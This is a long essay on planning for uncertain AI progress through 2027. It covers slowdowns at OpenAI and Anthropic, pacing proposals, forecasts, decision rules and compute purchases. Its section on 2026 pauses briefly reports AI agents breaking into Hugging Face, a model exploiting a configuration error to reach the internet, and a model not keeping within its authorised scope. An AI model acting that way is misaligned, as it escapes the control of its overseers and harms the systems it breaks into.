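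METR's study therefore justifies planning for continued progress with more confidence, at least through 2027, because AI's help offsets part of any slowdown from other causes. It also makes acceleration a serious possibility that plans have to allow for, but not the most likely outcome, since the public evidence comes from one company, mostly on tasks that are easy to check, and shows a rate that rose once. The strongest sign of a change would be a second break in the trend that appears at several developers and that more compute can't explain. Another sign would be a model that independently made the most important contributions to training its successor. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't do this yet.

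## Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

AI may be speeding up its own development, but people still decide how fast to let it proceed. A developer chooses when to start a training run, how long to test the result and how soon to use a new model in its own research. Extending a trend from past models means assuming that developers will keep making these choices as they did before. Until mid-2026 they hardly ever chose to slow down, so there is almost no data on what happens when they do.

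### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early signs that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, but smaller runs continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

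In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026; The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. Before the end of the year, Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2.

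On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay that was not a response to an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to areas such as security, monitoring and alignment (making AI act as people intend).

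Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company recently paused general releases of frontier models. But Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, points out.

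### What a six-week delay costs

A six-week delay is about a third of a four-month doubling time (42 of 122 days). If Anthropic makes up none of the delay, its models' time horizons will stay 21% below what they would have been (2^(−42/122) = 0.79), because the whole curve moves six weeks later. The shortfall would be 28% if time horizons doubled every 89 days and 13% if they doubled every 207 days.

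This correction is small for a two-year plan. It lowers the middle projection for February 2028 from 768 hours to about 605, when the projection's typical error was already a factor of three to five in either direction. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, which would lower the projection by 13% if the company made up none of that time. METR's measurements are too noisy to show a difference that small.

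Anthropic will probably make up part of its delay, because only pretraining has to wait. Researchers can keep looking for better methods and giving existing models more reinforcement learning, and new chips will keep arriving. Suppose methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and Anthropic's compute grows 4-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. A run that starts six weeks late can then use 17% more compute and methods that are 16% more efficient. The delayed model should therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, and may not be far below the trend for its date.

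Anthropic can't recover the help the new model would have given its researchers during the delay, or any capabilities work the reassigned employees would have done. If Anthropic makes up half the delay, the shortfall is 11%. Customers who can switch suppliers may lose even less, since they can buy from OpenAI unless OpenAI slows down too.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wants a much longer slowdown than six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier developer, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s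 3 steps to pace AI development*.

An extra year is nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's delay. If the time horizon doubles every four months and models would reach the critical level in two years, taking three years would mean a doubling every six months, and taking four years would mean one every eight months.

The second essay, published with the announcement of the delay, contains five principles for legislation. Gupta lists them in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*: mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders with the power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build a more capable one, and safety standards that developers must meet before they go further. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He still considers a full pause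 "both infeasible and undesirable".

The cost of a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is at research. Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait, so they lose only the difference:

time lost = w × (1 − 1/g)

Here w is the length of the wait, and g is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
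|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait has a small downside while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a much bigger one if progress starts to accelerate out of control, which is when Amodei wants the wait to slow it down. The wait also limits how many generations of models can help build the next in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four.

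Anthropic's unreleased models of August, September and November 2026 came a month or two apart. A 14-day wait would barely affect that schedule, but a 90-day wait would have kept the August model out of capabilities research until November. The effect would depend heavily on the legal definition, though. Asianet Newsable describes the proposal as covering a "significantly more capable" model, and a developer might avoid that description by making many small improvements.

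### The open letter, a ban and Plan A

In July, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan interpret the signatories as wanting the option to slow down, rather than an immediate slowdown. Giving governments those tools would make it easier to start a slowdown later, but wouldn't change the pace in the meantime.

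The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities (Common Dreams, 2026) and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. If Congress passed it, American frontier models would stop improving until those regulations were written.

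Plan A, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes good decisions and reaches a deal with China. Under the deal, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The inspection technology would take another one to two years to develop.

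Plan A also allows for the danger of going too slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project estimates that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to develop a decisive AI, but cheating would gradually become easier as chips got cheaper and methods improved. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, therefore thinks the deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

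Even in this scenario, AI matches the best human minds in the mid-2030s, only about five years later than on the OECD's fastest path. A planner who thinks such a deal is likely has more time but still has to prepare for very capable AI.

### Rivals, governments and investors

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that OpenAI released Astra after outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

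Developers also fear losing ground to China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. His September essay asked for cooperation and also called for tighter controls on the chips China can buy. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

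Even governments willing to slow down would struggle to check that the other side had done so. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by the nuclear treaties of the 1970s, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building would still need a way to measure progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, but perplexity did not reflect most of the gains from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025.

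Investors have so far been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading doesn't prove that shareholders like delays, and they may object if a rival takes Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic had warned them before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

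The voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and none of these forces makes a much longer one likely in 2027. Slowing the whole American industry by a year would probably require a law. Trump can veto one until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress. For 2027, planners can reasonably allow for models arriving weeks or a few months late. They can also keep a separate plan for a legal slowdown, because the break-in at Hugging Face changed the politics of AI within weeks and a worse incident could change it further.

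Planners who start from published forecasts risk counting a deliberate slowdown twice. In 2026, forecasts for human-level AI on the prediction sites Metaculus and Kalshi moved to later dates, despite reports of rapid progress. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for deliberate pacing. He offers this only as a theory, but planners should check whether a forecast already includes a slowdown before adding one.

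### Too weak, or too good for incumbents

Some safety researchers think Amodei's proposals would barely slow AI. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in them would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. The waiting period would still allow four to six generations a year, which could bring very fast progress if each one is a large step.

The power to block unsafe models could slow developers more, but it requires tests that can identify an unsafe model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to identify one reliably, and that companies could end up continuing dangerously with official approval. thezvi also doubts that the tests would constrain developers, and says that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

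Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has now promised to make legislation a priority, so the bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will show whether Bullock is right.

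Other critics think pacing would give an advantage to the companies that propose it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours. It claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president.

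The worry about newcomers is partly right. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a successful one would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. However, a limit on the most capable models hurts the leaders most, because everyone below the limit can catch up.

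### Whether expecting a race helps to cause one

Some critics believe that expecting rapid progress helps cause it. A company that expects its rivals to have much better models next year buys more chips to keep up. Its rivals see the order and buy more too, and the extra computing power produces the progress they all expected. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026) goes further and claims that people in the industry have partly manufactured the race.

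Whether a developer pauses can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two developers can each pause or race, and each values a joint pause at 4, racing while the other pauses at 3, a race between both at 2, and pausing while the other races at 0. If each thinks the other will race with probability p, pausing is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p. Pausing is better only if p is below one third. Both developers would prefer a joint pause, but both will race if each thinks the other is even 40% likely to race.

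If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner gains a decisive advantage, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance about the rival's plans no longer helps. The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a larger advantage for the winner also leaves less room for agreement. Politicians who say that the winner of the AI race takes everything may therefore make a slowdown harder, whether or not they are right.

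In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the belief that doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the same essay justified continuing the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. If enough developers reason this way, each one's decision to continue confirms what the others expected.

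Expectations influence the pace of AI progress, since investors have paid for huge increases in compute before seeing returns. But expectations alone can't produce progress. Herbert Simon's confidence in 1960 did not produce the machines he predicted, because nobody knew how to build them. Expectations matter most when researchers have a method that improves with more money.

Preparing for rapid progress is also different from pursuing it. Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" measures, which prepare for dangerous automated research but would sacrifice little if the danger proves exaggerated. A useful test is whether a measure would make the next model arrive sooner. Ordering more chips or handing more research to AI would, but better security, independent testing and retraining for workers would not. A frontier developer can easily cause the progress it says it is only preparing for, whereas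 a hospital's planning has almost no effect on the pace.

Governments can also intensify a race while they prepare for one. American chip controls could buy time for safety work, but they may also convince Beijing that Washington intends to win. In the Leuven model, a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see losing control of AI as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about AI incidents with China would prepare both countries for fast progress and give both a reason to slow down.

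## Weighing the cost of planning for too much progress against too little

The evidence so far favours continued progress through 2027, but planners also have to consider the cost of being wrong, which varies greatly between decisions. A bank wastes some money if it prepares for AI hackers and none attack, but a company may go bankrupt if it borrows heavily to launch a product that needs next year's models and those models aren't good enough.

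### A rule for precautions

Suppose a precaution costs C, and fast progress would cause a loss L that the precaution would prevent. A planner who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. One who skips it loses L if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, which averages p × L, where p is the probability of fast progress. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is larger than C, or:

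p > C / L

Two cases with invented numbers show how much the probability needed to justify a plan can vary. The bank's safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if progress is fast, so it is worthwhile if the probability of fast progress is above 1/20, or 5%. The company's product gains 2 if progress continues and loses 10 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that progress continues, the product breaks even when 2p = 10(1 − p), so it is worthwhile only if p is above 10/12, or about 83%.

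A planner who puts continued progress at 60% should buy the safeguard, which saves 11 on average (0.6 × 20 − 1), and refuse the product, which loses 2.8 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10). She can consistently prepare for continued progress in one decision and decline to count on it in the other. Colleagues who put it at 10% or 80% would make the same two choices, so the three don't need to agree on a forecast.

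The rule depends on a good estimate of the loss. If the bank's loss could be anywhere from 5 to 100, the threshold could range from 20% down to 1%. Good estimates are scarce, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts how likely various harms would be under specific scenarios of AI progress. If a safeguard prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles, to 10% in the bank's case. Averages also mislead anyone who can't survive the bad outcome. A company with reserves of 8 should count a loss of 10 as much worse than five times a loss of 2.

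A more awkward problem is that the rule seems to justify any precaution if the possible loss is large enough. If L is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million. Nobody can tell whether a particular AI disaster has a probability of one in a million or one in a hundred million, so the rule gives little guidance in such cases. It is most useful when the threshold is at least a few per cent, because forecasters can roughly estimate probabilities of that size.

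### The forecasts on offer in 2026

Most published forecasts give a date for some milestone in AI ability, and the milestones differ a great deal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by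 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's mid-2026 update, one forecaster gave this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the estimates from the project's model, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident.

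In the simplest version of that model, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. But the date depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives nearly four years, while the 4-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives 13 months. The project also extrapolates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo finds it somewhat reassuring that all three methods give similar dates. However, the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have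 unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

On Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, the community makes predictions about two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind must be a single system that can do various things a typical college graduate can do. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the examples of answering the math questions on an American college entrance test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

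Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the full criteria for the stronger kind. The system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and average 90% on a broad set of exam questions. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari with robotic hands.

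| Milestone | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | 80% by January 2035 |
| General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AGI as the expert panel defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |

The ranges for the two kinds of general AI and for AGI cover the middle half of the probability. The figures for general AI come from late October 2026. The early end of the weaker system's range had already passed by then, so some forecasters had probably not updated their predictions for a while.

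### Why the dates are decades apart

Different definitions account for part of the spread, since AI could replace programmers years before it can do every other office job. But a definition that seems stricter doesn't always come with a later date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus definition overly stringent because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI. Yet the Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier than that of the expert panel, whose definition requires no robot. The Metaculus definition is otherwise easier to meet, because it consists of a few fixed tests, and a single demonstration is enough to pass the robot and conversation tests, whereas the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and adds a limit on cost.

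The AI Futures Project also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The other forecasts are for what will actually happen, so a planner who expects a deliberate slowdown should add the delay only to the project's dates.

The expert panel was asked to predict what its members will agree on later, which isn't quite the same as estimating the probability that the event will happen. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after critics pointed out an error involving this kind of question.

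People who expect the same benchmark scores can also disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the AI company Mechanize. Someone who thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work can see every score rise as predicted and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

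Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even a planner who knew which expert to trust would still face about half the uncertainty. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI to arrive early, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work by 2028, the most likely year in his forecast. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

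Forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows the AI Futures forecasters moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists a median of June 2033 for the stronger kind of general AI as of October 2025. Over the next twelve months, that median moved more than two and a half years earlier.

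The choice of forecaster matters less than it seems to for many decisions. Suppose the bank's loss and the product's success both depend on human-level AI arriving by the end of 2030. Metaculus gives this a chance of about 50%. Toby Ord, whose median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and double the rate of scientific progress, gives about 20% within five years. The expert panel gives 20% by 2039, so its figure for 2030 must be lower. All of these forecasts are far below the 83% that the product needs. Metaculus and Ord are both well above the 5% that justifies the safeguard, and only someone who follows the expert panel faces a close decision about it. The choice of forecaster matters most for decisions whose thresholds lie between about 5% and 50%.

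### Planning without a probability

Some planners will see this spread and decide not to trust any probability. They can use minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for what actually happened. The planner works out the largest regret possible for each option and picks the option with the smallest. The table shows this calculation for the bank and the company.

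| Choice | Regret if progress is fast | Regret if it is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skip the safeguard | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Launch the product | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse the product | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under minimax regret, the planner buys the safeguard and refuses the product, as the planner with a 60% forecast did. But the rule is not as free of probabilities as it appears. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, the planner's largest regret is C if she takes it and L − C if she doesn't, so minimax regret favors taking it whenever C/L is below one half. With two options and two possible outcomes, someone who believed the odds were fifty-fifty would make the same choice.

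The planner also has to decide which outcomes to include, because the rule gives a far-fetched disaster as much influence as a likely one. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) includes three scenarios for economic policy: business as usual, AGI in twenty years and AGI in five. Korinek gave each more than a 10% chance. The planner therefore still has to make some judgment of probability when choosing which outcomes to include.

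Keeping options open often works better than either rule. Suppose the company can spend 0.3 on a prototype, wait a year to see whether the models improve, and launch only if they do. Being late reduces its gain from 2 to 1.5. At a 60% chance of continued progress, this plan earns 0.6 on average (0.6 × 1.5 − 0.3), while launching now loses 2.8. It is profitable on average whenever the chance is above 20%, compared with 83% for an immediate launch. Being able to decide later is worth more the less the company knows today. Korinek suggests something similar for governments, such as a small basic income that they can raise if AI starts to displace workers on a large scale.

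Waiting helps only if the planner learns something useful in time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to clear up until it does arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. The company's plan to wait a year also depends on what it learns. If the year of waiting gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the plan's average gain falls from 0.6 to about 0.1. At 15%, the company does better to drop the product.

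### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

Some people who work on AI safety argue that they should plan for powerful AI to arrive early even if it will probably arrive late. If it arrives in 2027, only those already working on the problem will have time to help, so each of them matters more. The danger that AI systems take control from people may also be greater, since there will have been less time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives at a given time. A planner has to multiply this expected impact by the probability of that arrival time.

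Take Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years. Work that helps only in that case needs more than four times the leverage of work that helps only later (0.8/0.2). This is a high bar, but neglect could clear it. If a thousand people can help with an early arrival and ten thousand with a late one, and an extra person's value falls in proportion to the number already there, leverage is ten times higher in the early case. (Those head counts are invented.)

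Forethought replies that people who have more time will also have more resources. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has historically grown 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it between two and six times as large. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and if the transition were slower, they might be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers that they could control.

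The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers estimated this for two cases, with AI research becoming fully automated in 2027 or in 2035. Both rated the 2035 future as better, one by 29% and the other by 54%. The largest factor against 2027 was the risk that a handful of people would seize power. These estimates imply that reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The researchers warn that they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day. Even if their estimates are right, an adjustment of 30–50% is small compared with a tenfold difference in neglect, so the argument depends mainly on how large the difference in neglect really is.

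Forethought gives different advice to different groups. It says experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately should probably focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early, because money will be hard to spend well in a hurry and skilled people will be scarce. It advises funders to focus on arrival nearer to 2035. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the world that follows, rather than prevent a takeover, to plan for about 2045.

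Ord defends slow projects with a calculation. A book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at early arrival is more neglected and more concrete, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. One reader of *Broad Timelines* on LessWrong agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should focus on early arrival.

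Ord's case is strongest for the community as a whole, which can prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI and pursue slow projects at the same time. He thinks safety specialists may already focus too much on early arrival, while governments and the rest of society do too little to hedge against it. A ministry that has done nothing shouldn't take his defence of slow projects as a reason to wait.

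### The cost of crying wolf

Planning for fast progress usually involves telling other people to expect it, and they may stop listening if it doesn't come. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Leicht (2024) describes what might happen if progress plateaus. Politicians could relax because nothing alarming is happening, while companies press them to remove rules to restart progress. People who warned of fast-growing dangers would look wrong, and would begin to lose policymakers' trust in both their old proposals and their new ones.

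He thinks a plateau would be an especially bad time to lose credibility. Chips keep getting cheaper and AI keeps spreading into daily life, so when progress resumes, developers have more computing power and more people depend on AI. The next jump could then be faster and do more damage than it would have without the pause, just when governments have stopped paying attention.

Progress has not plateaued since Leicht wrote in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model came out. AI agents, which he gave as an example of something that might not appear within a few years, are now in wide use. His point about credibility doesn't depend on the timing of a plateau, and it also applies to people who announced a slowdown after 2024 and damaged their own credibility.

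The decision rule can include this cost. Suppose the bank's security chief has to raise a loud alarm to get her safeguard, and a false alarm would lose her trust worth 3. The safeguard then costs 1 + 3(1 − p) on average and prevents an average loss of 20p, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 17%, instead of 5%. She can avoid most of the lost trust by describing the risk accurately. A quiet year would show she was wrong if she had said serious AI attacks were coming that year, but not if she had said that there was a one-in-ten chance of them and that the safeguard was cheap.

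Ord worries that this will happen in 2027, because media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction when its authors had meant it as an important illustration. He recommends giving a range of dates, since most people treat a single year as a deadline after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. Leicht advises governments to hedge their predictions and build up expert staff who can follow the technology, which is useful whether AI speeds up or stalls.

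### How to set a trigger

A trigger lets a planner delay an expensive action without arguing the whole question again later. The easiest way to design a trigger is to start with the action. "Review our strategy" is too vague, because a review can end without any change. A better action might be for a named manager to start retraining 200 staff, with money the board has already approved.

Next comes the lead time. Suppose a firm needs twelve months to retrain its staff and wants to finish before AI can do month-long tasks (170 hours) with 80% success. The threshold has to be low enough to leave that much time:

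threshold = target × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months, they double three times in twelve months, and the threshold is 21 hours. If they double every 89 days, METR's fastest estimate, the threshold is about 10 hours. Allowing three more months for someone to test the models and publish the results lowers that to about 5 hours. A firm that would suffer more from being late than from being early should use the fastest credible pace.

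A firm should also tie the trigger to the level itself, not to the date when it expects that level to be reached. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. (Naam's figure for the same model is 4 hours.) A firm that had planned to start checking in December would have learned this seven months late.

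The indicator has to move early enough to be useful. Korinek suggests following technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption, and productivity and employment statistics. Productivity and employment statistics measure AI's effect on the economy most directly, but they move too late for a firm with a twelve-month lead time to use as a trigger. Benchmarks move early but are noisy, so a single result can easily cross a threshold by luck.

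The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner gives fast progress a 30% chance, and that her indicator would cross its threshold in 90% of cases where progress is fast and 20% where it is slow. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the probability of fast progress rises to 66% (0.27/0.41). If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also crosses, it rises to 90%. If the first indicator doesn't cross, the probability falls to 5%.

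The company should therefore wait for both indicators before launching its product, because one alone leaves the probability below 83%. The bank should buy the safeguard at once rather than wait for a trigger, since 30% is far above its threshold of 5%, and the probability would still be just high enough even if the indicator didn't cross. The second indicator also has to differ in kind from the first. If two models cross the same line on METR's tasks, any fault in those tasks affects both results, so a firm might combine a time horizon with evidence from its own work, such as how often staff have to correct the AI's output.

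## Plans for AI developers

AI developers have to act on an assumption about how fast AI will progress earlier than almost anyone else, because they commit to paying for computing capacity a year or more before they can use it. The assumption also affects when they build safeguards and which safety research they fund.

### Buying compute before the revenue exists

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic had to decide early that year how much compute it would have in 2027, because a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve. He had a hunch that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and was about 95% sure of it within ten. He was much less sure when customers would pay for it. Even if AI invents a new drug, companies still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. He thought trillions of dollars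 in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of around $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that expected this growth could order $1 trillion of compute a year for the following five years, or $5 trillion in total. The table shows how far revenue would fall short of that cost if growth were slower.

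| Actual growth in revenue | Revenue rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | none |
| Ninefold a year | $810 billion | $190 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the buyer. Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for the full tenfold increase. If demand exceeded that capacity, Anthropic would have to turn customers away, which would cost far less than bankruptcy.

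Patel objected that such cautious purchases would suit someone who thought the geniuses were ten years away. He said he would happily spend $5 trillion on them if they were coming, since they could start their own companies or speed up AI research while other firms were slow to hire them. Amodei replied that a company that bought compute for their arrival in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if they came in mid-2028. His reply is sound, but it means that a developer may, like Amodei, buy compute for slower progress than it forecasts, so outsiders can't tell what it believes about AI progress from how much it buys.

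Misjudging demand also changes how much compute is left for research. In Amodei's simplified example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. At the same prices, if customers need only $25 billion of the compute, the developer loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of compute for research. If they need $70 billion, the developer earns a profit of $110 billion but has $30 billion of compute for research.

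In 2026 Anthropic turned out to have bought too little compute to meet customer demand. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar of compute in the second quarter, compared with $1.50 in Amodei's example, and that it linked the improvement to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months. About half of that came in the third quarter, which implies an annual rate of roughly $67 billion.

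### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

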